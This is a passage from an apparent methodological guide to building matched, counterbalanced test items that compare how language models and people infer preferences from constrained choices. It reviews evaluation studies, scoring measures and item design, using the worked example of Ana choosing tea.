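- Pressure: "At half past [ten / eleven], Ana read a message from her manager that told everyone to take tea. At eleven, Ana took tea."

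The earlier time leaves Ana free in the first two items and constrains her in the third. Both versions now mention that the coffee ran out, so they suggest equally strongly that it is popular, which also helps with unintended beliefs.

The time is now the only cue left. In the availability story, "half past ten" always means that Ana was free. To break this link, the writer can fix the restocking in half of the stories and move Ana instead:

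| Coffee restocked at | Ana takes tea at | Could she have had coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Half past ten | Eleven | Yes |
| Half past eleven | Eleven | No |
| Eleven | Half past ten | No |
| Eleven | Half past eleven | Yes |

Each time now appears equally often with each answer, so a system has to compare the two times. Some systems may make mistakes with the times rather than with the preferences, and a factual question such as "Was there coffee when Ana took her tea?" can show this. A few controls without clock times are also useful, because a system could learn to compare the two times and ignore everything else.

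### Editing a text to change the answer

Researchers have long used small edits to test whether a system follows the meaning of a text. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes edits that experts made to items from ten existing benchmarks, usually to change the correct answer. In DROP, a reading test, an edit might turn "shortest" into "longest". The edited items around one original form a contrast set. The small edits keep most of the original's surface cues, so when the correct answer changes, those cues point to the wrong one.

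Models that were close to the best available at the time did much worse on the edited items. On DROP, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model got every item in a set right, including the original, for only 39.0% of the sets. Accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The edited items were not much harder for people. On the four benchmarks where members of Gardner's team answered items they had not written, their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

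They warn that a contrast set can show that a model has failed but can't confirm that it has understood, because nobody can write every possible edit. Non-binding controls have the same limit. A system that discounts when the canteen has restocked the coffee is reacting to something other than Ana's options, but a system that passes may be using a cue that nobody has thought of.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited texts for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A simple classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored about 80% on other originals but only 51% on edited ones, which is no better than guessing. When trained on both kinds of review, it scored 83.7% on originals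 and 87.3% on edited ones.

The improvement came from the shared text. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each then appeared with both answers, as Ana's ten-minute break does, and no longer helped predict the answer.

Editing leaves traces that a model can detect. The language model BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If a writer always starts with a free-choice story and edits it into a constrained one, a system may learn to recognise the edited text. To prevent this, the writer can fill in both versions from a template at the same time, or start half of the item families from the constrained version.

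People also tend to make the same edits repeatedly. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that when workers rely on simple patterns, their edits change only a few of the features that matter. In Ana's case, the coffee would always have "run out". Other stories should use a delivery that never came, a broken machine, or a colleague who took the last cup, each with its own non-binding control.

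### When an edit leaves the answer unclear

Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to two of the benchmarks that had passed their audit, OpenToM and ToMATO. They had GPT-5 find the words the answer depended on and change them, for example from "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. They then compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: one with no extra training, one trained on correct answers alone (supervised fine-tuning), and one trained to write out its reasoning before answering, with a reward for correct answers (reinforcement fine-tuning).

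| Training | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, rewritten | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Correct answers only | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Reasoning, with rewards | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

The model trained only on correct answers lost 17 and 14 points, while the one trained to reason lost 8 and 5. So even benchmarks that passed the audit may contain cues that a model can learn. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some cues.

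The untrained model's accuracy hardly changed, but that doesn't mean it followed the edits. A model that is right on 45% of the originals and 46% of the rewrites might never have got both versions of the same story right. The model trained on answers alone must have got both versions right in at least 83.1 + 66.0 − 100 = 49.1% of the OpenToM pairs, or 59% of those where it got the original right. Zhong and colleagues report this minimum. Counting the pairs directly, as the BigToM paper does, would have been more informative.

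Inspection showed that most of the errors remaining after reinforcement training came from rewrites that left the correct answer unclear. This is easy to do by accident. If a writer changes "Ana likes coffee" to "Ana dislikes coffee" but leaves in a later remark that she missed her morning espresso, readers could reasonably disagree about what she wants.

The drop in accuracy became smaller when the researchers removed the ambiguous pairs. However, choosing which pairs to remove by looking at a model's mistakes is risky, because ambiguous pairs that the model happened to get right stay in the test and make the remaining drop look smaller than it should. The researchers do not report how many pairs were ambiguous, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. It is safer for people to check every pair for ambiguity before any model answers it.

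### Constraints that are not there

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, had people judge every item first. They started from a question that had spread on social media, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may favour driving whatever the question, so they paired each question with one in which the constraint is removed. For example, someone who is only buying a gift card at the car wash can walk.

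CORE-100 contains 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a minimal edit. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and two more compared the versions for other differences. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed, and their versions differ in length by 0.25 words on average. In an earlier set by the same team, the versions differed by about 10 words, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the team checked met CORE-100's standard for a minimal edit.

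All ten models that Li and colleagues tested applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. When the constraint did not apply, the models still chose the answer it would have required in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on cases where the constraint applied, with almost every answer correct, but it also acted on an absent constraint in 18% of the other cases and ranked fourth when both kinds were counted. The 10% figure somewhat understates human error, because Li and colleagues also used those people's judgments to decide which items to keep.

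These scenarios are about practical advice and don't require inferring what a person prefers, so the percentages don't measure how often a system would wrongly discount Ana's choice. They do show that recent models can apply a constraint that isn't there, an error that wouldn't appear in a test with only constrained stories.

CORE-100 has another control that can be used in a preference test. One version adds a clause that states the constraint ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and another adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and form ("the couch has a light gray fabric cover"). This separates the effect of the clause's content from the effect of adding any clause. A non-binding control is a harder test because it repeats the constraint itself as well as the sentence's form.

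Li and colleagues also varied the distance in the car wash question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that applied the constraint would answer "drive" at every distance with about the same confidence. Instead, all seven models in this experiment became less likely to choose walking as the distance grew, much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. The constraint only made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount. One model answered correctly at every distance, but mainly because it had little tendency to choose walking in the first place.

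Ana's story allows a similar check. If coffee is available but the machine is further away than the tea urn, her choice of tea is weaker evidence of a preference, so the distance should affect the rating. If the coffee has run out, the distance should make no difference. A system whose rating still changes with the distance is not fully accounting for the lack of coffee.

Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues told a language model grader about the constraint, and it marked nearly every correct answer to the constraint-free questions as wrong. If a test asks for written explanations of Ana's choice, the grader should see the exact version of the story that was used, without a note that the item is about missing coffee.

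### Experiments the system may already know

A system can also recognise a whole story. Language models are trained on textbooks and articles that describe the Castro essay experiment and its result. A model that gives the published ratings may be judging the writer as people do, or it may be repeating its training data. The car wash question now has the same problem, since the training data of newer models may include the answer that circulated after the question became famous.

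A researcher can check for this by varying the content and the framing separately. The content is either the published story or a new one with the same structure, such as an assigned speech about an invented town's plan for a bridge. For the framing, the prompt either names the experiment or presents the story as an ordinary reading task. Combining these options gives four versions of each item.

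If the model makes too little allowance for the essay having been assigned only in the published story, it is probably relying on recall. If it does so only when the prompt names the experiment, it is probably producing the result it associates with the name. A similar result in all four versions makes both explanations less likely but does not rule them out. The model may have learned from textbooks that people generally give too little weight to instructions, and may apply this to any story about an assigned speech.

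New content can also change the answer for legitimate reasons. Readers may think hardly anyone cares about the bridge, or that nobody would refuse to speak in favour of it. People therefore need to rate the new stories as well, and researchers should compare how far the model's answers differ from people's on the old story with how far they differ on the new one. The human raters should see only the versions that do not name the experiment, because a title such as "a study of correspondence bias" would tell them what the researcher expects.

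Ana's stories will become familiar too once someone publishes them. A template makes it easy to write extra item families, so the researcher can keep some private and test each new system on both sets. If a later system matches people much better on the published families than on the private ones, and earlier systems showed no such gap, the later system's training data probably included the published items.

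## The whistleblowing physician: comparing people and language models on the same scenarios

After removing obvious cues from the items, researchers still have to choose how to compare a model's ratings with people's. They often check whether the two sets of ratings correlate across scenarios. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found that a model can do well on this check and still differ considerably from people in the motives it attributes to a person.

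### One physician, four decisions

In the story, a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each reader sees one version and rates statements about Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6.

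The human ratings come from an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues, in which one sample of 125 people read about a recent event in their own team and another of 742 read about something they had heard of later. Wu and Dreher gave both texts to five language models and asked each to answer as a person of a given age and gender. They collected 200 answers from each model for every version.

The models largely agreed with people about Bauer's character. Both rated it highest after a report to the compliance department or the authorities, and lower after silence or a report to the newspaper. The table shows how much the average ratings differed between silence and any kind of report, for the text that the smaller sample read.

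| | Good character | Wanted to help others | Wanted to harm others | Wanted to do their duty | Wanted to benefit themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 |
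| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 |

A report raised every model's rating of Bauer's desire to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but did not raise people's average rating. People's ratings of hostility after a report were also higher than any model's.

The human figure of −0.01 is an average across reports to different recipients, which people rated differently. They thought Bauer slightly more helpful after a report to the compliance department or the authorities than after silence, but 0.44 points less helpful after a report to the newspaper. Llama also rated the newspaper version below silence, by 0.73 points, while the other four models rated it well above silence.

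These four versions are not matched pairs. Bauer does something different in each, so readers should reach different conclusions, and the text never varies what Bauer could have done. The models are also no longer the newest (the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024). The study is therefore more useful here as a lesson in scoring than as evidence about how current systems read constraints.

The same material could produce a matched pair. Bauer would send the information to the newspaper in both versions, but the hospital would have a compliance department in only one. Without such a department, going to the press is weaker evidence that Bauer wanted to humiliate Schmitt.

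### What a correlation misses

Llama's average character ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, again using the text that the smaller sample read:

| | Silence | Compliance department | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.70 | 4.34 | 4.05 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.09 | 5.08 | 4.98 | 4.08 |

People rated Bauer 0.68 points higher for going to the newspaper than for staying silent. Llama rated the two almost identically (difference −0.01, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.15). The correlation is high because Llama, like people, gave clearly higher ratings to the other two reports. If the story had been written to compare silence with the newspaper, the model would have failed the test, but the correlation would not have shown the failure.

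A correlation also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose people rate Ana's preference for tea at 90 after a free choice, 82 after a default, 68 after a request and 58 after an order. A model's ratings of 90, 89.2, 87.8 and 86.8 would correlate perfectly with theirs, although its constraint effect for the order is 3.2 points instead of 32. With only the two versions of a matched pair, the correlation is always 1 or −1, unless one set of ratings doesn't change.

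Other measures of similarity can be even less informative. Wu and Dreher also calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of averages, here the five ratings for each of the four decisions. The models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 on the smaller sample's text. Answering 3.5 to every question would have scored 0.964, higher than all five models. Before adopting a measure, researchers should calculate how a system that ignores constraints would score on it.

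### Scoring the difference between versions

It is safer to score the constraint effect directly. For each item family i, the researcher calculates three numbers:

Hᵢ = the constraint effect in people's average ratings

Mᵢ = the constraint effect in the model's average ratings

Dᵢ = Mᵢ − Hᵢ

A negative Dᵢ means that the model discounts the choice less than people do, and a positive Dᵢ means that it discounts more.

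The same subtraction works for Bauer, although the contrast there is between two acts. With the text that the smaller sample read, Llama's contrast between the newspaper and silence was −0.01, smaller than people's 0.68, so D is −0.69. With the other text, people's ratings rose from 2.64 to 2.83 and Llama's from 4.04 to 4.56, so Llama's contrast was larger and D is 0.52 − 0.19 = +0.33.

The average of the two values is −0.18, which makes the model look closer to people than it was in either case. The researcher should therefore also report the average absolute value of D, which is 0.51 here. Some of the discrepancy may come from the human samples, because only about 30 people read each version in the smaller one.

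The constraint effect has a limitation too, since it can be the same even when the ratings differ. People who rate Ana's preference at 90 and 50 have an effect of 40, and so does a model that answers 100 and 60, although the model is more confident that she prefers tea in both versions. Reporting the two averages alongside the effect shows this difference, and also whether the ratings have reached the end of the scale, where they can't move further. In two of the four versions of Bauer's story, Gemini gave the top rating to all three statements about duty every time.

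People and models can also differ in how their ratings relate to each other. People who thought Bauer wanted to harm others gave lower character ratings, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. In Ana's case, a researcher can check whether readers who think she felt less free also rate her preference for tea lower, and whether the model's answers show the same link. Wu and Dreher warn that such links don't show how anyone reached a judgment, because each reader gave all the ratings together.

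### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has eight item families in which the alternative is missing, and both people and a model rate them from 0 to 100. In the first family, people give Ana 88 after a free choice and 50 when the coffee has run out, so H is 38. The model gives 92 and 48, so M is 44 and D is +6. The figures for all eight families, which are invented, are as follows:

| Item family | People's effect (H) | Model's effect (M) | Difference (D) |
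|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | 38 | 44 | +6 |
| Bus or tram | 42 | 32 | −10 |
| Blue or black pen | 31 | 33 | +2 |
| Aisle or window seat | 45 | 41 | −4 |
| Apple or pear | 29 | 37 | +8 |
| Tennis or badminton | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Soup or salad | 36 | 34 | −2 |
| Novel or biography | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| Average | 37 | 36 | −1 |

The 95% interval for the average difference is

average D ± t × s ÷ √n

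where n is the number of families, s is the standard deviation of D across them, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. Here s is 6.05 and t is 2.36, so the interval is −1 ± 5.1, or from −6.1 to 4.1. The same formula gives separate intervals for people's effect and the model's, using the spread of H or M.

The calculation uses the spread across families because the researcher wants to know how the model would do on other stories of this kind. Running the model 1,000 times on the tea story would give a very precise figure for that story but no information about the tram story. Wu and Dreher similarly note that their 200 answers per version are repeated samples from one system rather than 200 independent respondents. Their intervals also apply to a single story, so they can't show how much the results would change with another story.

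If different people rate each family, the spread of D already includes the uncertainty in the human averages. But if the same people rate several families, an unusually sceptical reader affects the averages for all of them, and the analysis has to account for this.

### When a difference is small enough to ignore

The interval from −6.1 to 4.1 includes zero, so the researcher has no clear evidence that the model differs from people. But it also includes −6, so the model may discount noticeably too little. As with placebo questions, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model and people agree.

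Equivalence testing addresses this by assuming that the effects differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a bound, the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then runs two tests, one to rule out a true difference at or below the negative bound and another to rule out one at or above the positive bound. If both possibilities are ruled out, the researcher can call the two effects equivalent. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds.

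Wu and Dreher used a bound of 0.20 points on their scale from 1 to 6. That is 4% of the range, or 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −5.1 to 3.1. This rules out the model discounting 4 points too much, but not 4 points too little, so the test fails. With 40 families and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −2.6 to 0.6, and the test would succeed.

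In the study itself, Wu and Dreher used the bound to test whether the models responded differently to the two texts, one about a recent event and the other about something heard later. The five models' ratings of Bauer's sense of duty differed between the texts by −0.06 to +0.07 points, and every difference was statistically equivalent to zero. The larger human sample gave ratings 0.34 points lower than the smaller one, but its members were also about 16 years older on average and had joined through a different route, so the text may not be the reason. The test does not show whether the models' ratings should have changed.

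Wu and Dreher did not apply the bound to the gaps between models and people. For the change in wanting to help others, the smallest gap is 0.66 points, for Llama, which is more than three times the bound.

A four-point bound may suit one constraint but be too generous for another. It is a tenth of the 40-point effect that an ideal observer shows when the coffee has run out. But if a default lowers the rating only from 90 to 82, a model could miss almost half of that effect and still pass. The researcher should therefore set a smaller bound for weak constraints. Splitting the human readers into two random groups and comparing their constraint effects also helps, because a model can hardly be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

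### How models explain what people do

The four other studies below examine models' explanations of behaviour. Each is relevant to part of the problem, though none covers what a person prefers after an alternative was missing, unknown or penalised.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models, all now superseded, for 30 biases. One was the fundamental attribution error, which is closely related to correspondence bias. The test compares a model's answers when the prompt casts it as the person acting with its answers when cast as an observer. GPT-4o scored 0.18, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

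The suite copies shared details word for word into both versions of a test, which should keep the behaviour and its result the same. But the versions differ in who explains the behaviour, not in what the person could have done. The scoring is also unsuitable for measuring constraint effects, because it usually divides the difference between two answers by the larger one. On a seven-point scale, a two-point difference scores 0.67 if the answers are 1 and 3, but 0.29 if they are 5 and 7.

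*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outcome fixed and varies the person's gender, nationality, race or religion, mostly through the name. For example, someone wins a national maths competition, and the model attributes the win to effort, ability, an easy task or luck. The people in the prompts don't choose between options, and their constraints don't vary.

The models' explanations depended on who the person was and whether a second person had the same result. When a second person also failed, all three of the main models attributed more of the failure to the person's own lack of effort or ability. This is another reason to leave Ana's colleagues out of her story and to use the same name in both versions. Raj and colleagues compared the models' answers across identities, not with human answers, so their results don't show whether people would respond the same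 way.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared models with people in *Actual or counterfactual?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They described two contestants trying to lift a box together and asked ten models how much credit or blame each contestant deserved. The force each contestant produces is their strength multiplied by their effort, so a contestant with strength 10 who makes 30% effort produces the same force, 3, as one with strength 3 who makes 100% effort. If the lift fails, a judge who considers only force blames them equally, while one who considers effort blames the stronger contestant more.

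People's judgments depended on how hard the contestants tried and how much harder they could have tried. Most of the models' judgments followed force more closely. The difference appeared mainly when the lift failed. In those cases, GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with the force account and 0.34 with the account that best describes people. When the lift succeeded, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, so those cases could hardly distinguish the two accounts. A preference test also needs items that would draw clearly different answers from a system that considers constraints and one that ignores them.

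This experiment varies effort, strength and the weight of the box, so neither the behaviour nor the outcome stays fixed. The result still suggests a possible weakness, because a model that judges people by what they did and gives too little weight to what they could have done might also overlook the missing coffee. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones generally agreed more closely with people.

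In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying the conditions of a choice. They gave 32 models stories in which something goes wrong and asked how much responsibility and blame each person deserved. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of the two possible targets. The platoon leader knows and could choose the empty building, but orders a strike on the occupied one.

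Within each template, the harmful outcome stays broadly the same, but what people know about the consequences varies. In some templates, their practical ability to prevent the harm varies too. The writers also changed the details and wording from story to story, which makes surface cues less useful but means that two versions are not a matched pair.

The best model, Grok 4.3, chose the same answer as two human experts 58% of the time, out of four options. Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both experts agreed, which makes scoring simple but removes the cases where people disagree.

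They also looked for directions in the internal activity of five smaller models that corresponded to features of the story, such as whether a person acted deliberately or could have prevented the harm. They then shifted the activity along each direction they found to see whether the model's judgment changed as theories of blame predict. Shifting it along the direction for deliberate action in the later middle layers consistently produced the predicted change. Shifting it along the direction for practical control, the feature closest to availability, rarely did.

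The benchmark tests pressure less directly than the other conditions. Each template fixes whether a person acts freely or under orders according to their role, so the soldier always acts under orders. The stories can't show whether a model would judge him differently if he had freely chosen to fire at the same building.

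## A complete item family, built step by step

An item family is the set of all versions built from one underlying scenario. The item family for Ana's scenario has thirteen texts: a free-choice baseline, three strengths each of limited availability, limited knowledge and pressure, and one non-binding control for each of those three conditions. The scenario uses a drinks machine with a display so that coffee can be hard to get without being popular, and Ana can be wrong about it without being careless.

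### The thirteen texts

The free-choice baseline is:

> Ana has a hot drink every day in her ten-minute break at 11:00. The canteen machine makes tea and coffee, and about half the staff take each. Tea was ready all morning, and a double delivery had left the office with too much of it. Today the machine started making coffee at 8:00 and continued until 12:00. The display showed the correct waiting time for coffee all morning, and Ana read and believed it at 11:00. At 10:30, Ana read a message from her manager: "Take what you like today." At 11:00, Ana took tea, drank it and went back to her desk.

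The sentences about the machine's coffee, the display and the message set availability, knowledge and pressure, respectively. Each of the other twelve texts replaces one of these sentences and keeps everything else the same.

| Text | Version | Replacement sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free choice | None |
| 2 | Availability, weak | Today the machine stopped making coffee at 10:00, for cleaning, and started again at 11:02. |
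| 3 | Availability, medium | Today the machine stopped making coffee at 10:00, for cleaning, and started again at 11:05. |
| 4 | Availability, strong | Today the machine stopped making coffee at 10:00, for cleaning, and started again at 12:00. |
| 5 | Availability, control | Today the machine stopped making coffee at 10:00, for cleaning, and started again at 10:30. |
| 6 | Knowledge, weak | The display, which Ana read and believed at 11:00, wrongly showed a 2-minute wait for coffee until 11:30. |
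| 7 | Knowledge, medium | The display, which Ana read and believed at 11:00, wrongly showed a 5-minute wait for coffee until 11:30. |
| 8 | Knowledge, strong | The display, which Ana read and believed at 11:00, wrongly showed a 60-minute wait for coffee until 11:30. |
| 9 | Knowledge, control | The display, which Ana read and believed at 11:00, wrongly showed a 60-minute wait for coffee until 10:30. |
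| 10 | Pressure, weak | At 10:30, Ana read a message from her manager: "You could take tea today." |
| 11 | Pressure, medium | At 10:30, Ana read a message from her manager: "Please do take tea today." |
| 12 | Pressure, strong | At 10:30, Ana read a message from her manager: "You must take tea today." |
| 13 | Pressure, control | At 11:30, Ana read a message from her manager: "You must take tea today." |

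Every text has 103 words, counting a clock time as one word. Each control differs from the strong version of its condition only in a time. In half the scenarios, the writer should move the break instead, as in the earlier controls with clock times.

The availability and knowledge texts use the same one-hour wait. In text 4, coffee is an hour away and Ana knows it, while in text 8 coffee is ready but she thinks it is an hour away. Someone who prefers coffee has the same reason to settle for tea in both texts, so an ideal observer rates them the same. If readers discount the choice more in text 4 than in text 8, they are treating a fact about the machine differently from a belief about it.

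The next table shows what an ideal observer would conclude. The percentages are invented; in a real test they would come from the calibration described for pressure.

| Constraint | People who prefer coffee but would take tea | Rating of Ana's preference for tea |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a control | 10% | 90 |
| 2-minute wait, real or believed | 20% | 82 |
| 5-minute wait, real or believed | 50% | 65 |
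| 60-minute wait, real or believed | 100% | 50 |
| "You could take tea" | 20% | 82 |
| "Please do take tea" | 45% | 68 |
| "You must take tea" | 70% | 58 |

The double delivery explains the manager's messages, but it also gives Ana a slight reason to take tea even when she is free, so the baseline may be a little below 90.

### Counterbalancing, factor by factor

In a second set of thirteen texts, Ana takes coffee, with too much coffee in the office and a machine that stops making tea. If 60% of readers' acquaintances prefer tea, whatever the text says about the staff, the constraint effect for a missing alternative is 33 points when Ana takes tea and 46 when she takes coffee. The average, 39.5, is close to the 40 points expected when the drinks are equally popular.

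The text mentions the options in the same order, "makes tea and coffee", even when the drinks swap elsewhere. The drink that Ana takes therefore comes first in one set and second in the other, which requires no extra prompts. This design can't separate the effect of the drink from the effect of the order of mention, but averaging over the sets removes both.

**The order of the answers.** Half of the prompts list tea as the first answer and half list coffee first. Answer order affects current models less than older ones, but it still affects them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions through all four positions. When models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for the smallest model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Position had almost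 no effect on models with extended reasoning. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even when told to think step by step, so a translated test needs its own check for order effects.

Unlike those questions, Ana's preference often has no right answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top choices. In the pairwise preference tasks in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order of the two texts decided between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

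Answer order matters because the constrained versions are meant to leave a reader unsure. A model might favour the first answer by 10 points when it is unsure and not at all when it is sure. If Ana's drink is listed first, the model gives 90 for the baseline and 60 for text 4, an effect of 30. If the other drink is listed first, it gives 90 and 40, an effect of 50. The correct effect is the average of the two, 40.

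A fixed correction would not work because the direction of the lean can change between questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked a model to compare statements in both orders. In each of two studies, about 9% of its choices flipped, but it clearly favoured the second statement in one study and neither statement in the other. Leans in judgments about longer scenarios can also be small. In the escalation part of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude picked the first of five shuffled answers 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if there were no lean.

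**The direction of the scale.** Half of the scales run from tea to coffee and half from coffee to tea. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models rate film reviews from 1 to 5 and then reversed the meaning of the numbers. Once converted back to the original scale, 8.5% to 19.5% of the ratings had changed. Some of that is ordinary randomness. When the models' settings allowed random variation, for six of the ten models reversing the scale changed more answers than repeating the prompt did.

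The shift can be as large as a real effect. In the survey simulations of *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length. For Ana, that would be 20 points, half the constraint effect of text 4. The remedy there was also to use each direction half the time.

To save prompts, the researcher can change the answer order and the scale direction together, so that the drink listed first is always at the 0 end. The researcher then converts every rating so that 100 stands for the drink Ana took.

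**Names and roles.** All thirteen versions keep the same name, but names should vary between scenarios, because a name that suggests what Ana likes can still change the size of the constraint effect. The text should not mention nationality, religion or similar traits. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave the same short descriptions of people to human participants and eleven models. Models trained to follow instructions often judged marginalised groups more favourably when the text named the group, although less direct tests still found bias against those groups. The person who applies pressure keeps the same role throughout an item family.

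Thirteen texts, two drinks and two answer orders make 13 × 2 × 2 = 52 prompts per scenario, or 2,028 prompts for 39 scenarios. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that shuffling answers does nothing about content that gives the answer away, so counterbalanced prompts still need the audit for surface cues.

### Thirteen lists for human readers

Each person should see only one version of Ana's story, but every condition across the stories. Otherwise, a group of unusually sceptical readers could lower the ratings for a single condition. A Latin square, a grid in which every number appears once in each row and column, meets both requirements.

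Each row in the grid below is a list that one group of people reads, and the numbers in the cells identify the thirteen texts. Each column represents three scenarios. Column 1 represents scenarios 1, 14 and 27, column 2 represents scenarios 2, 15 and 28, and so on up to scenario 39.

| List | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
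| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
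| 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If Ana's story is scenario 1, people with list 4 read the version in which coffee is an hour away, and people with list 8 read the version in which she only thinks it is. Everyone reads all 39 scenarios once and sees each condition three times. A computer should shuffle the reading order for each person, because the columns don't set it.

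Each of the 13 lists comes in four forms, one for each combination of drink and answer order. With ten people per form, the study needs 13 × 4 × 10 = 520 people, and each of the 2,028 prompts gets ten ratings.

Thirty-nine scenarios are a lot for one sitting, at about 4,000 words in total with several questions after each scenario. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* warns that long sets can make answers less valid because some people tire more than others. A simple solution is to give each person only scenarios 1 to 13, 14 to 26 or 27 to 39 from their list. Each person then sees each condition once, and the study needs 1,560 people to collect the same number of ratings.

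### Nothing in the prompt but the story

A model should see every prompt in a fresh context, with no earlier stories, answers or user remarks, because small additions can change its choices considerably. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families three kinds of choice, such as which of two groups to save. They presented each choice without a cue, with a cue towards option A and with a matching cue towards option B. A typical cue was a sentence stating the user's preference. On average, the cues shifted how often models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points, while repeating the prompt without a cue shifted it by 1 to 2.5 points.

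Some cues consisted of three worked examples in which the same group won, and these had much more influence in two of the three tasks when the models reasoned before answering. A previous story with its answer is also a worked example, so a model that has just rated three constrained choices near 50 may rate the next story near 50 because of those earlier ratings.

Asking questions in one conversation can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to seven models, all now old. When they varied the order of the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12% of questions asked separately and 59% of questions asked in one conversation. But its answers in the conversation also shifted away from those it gave separately.

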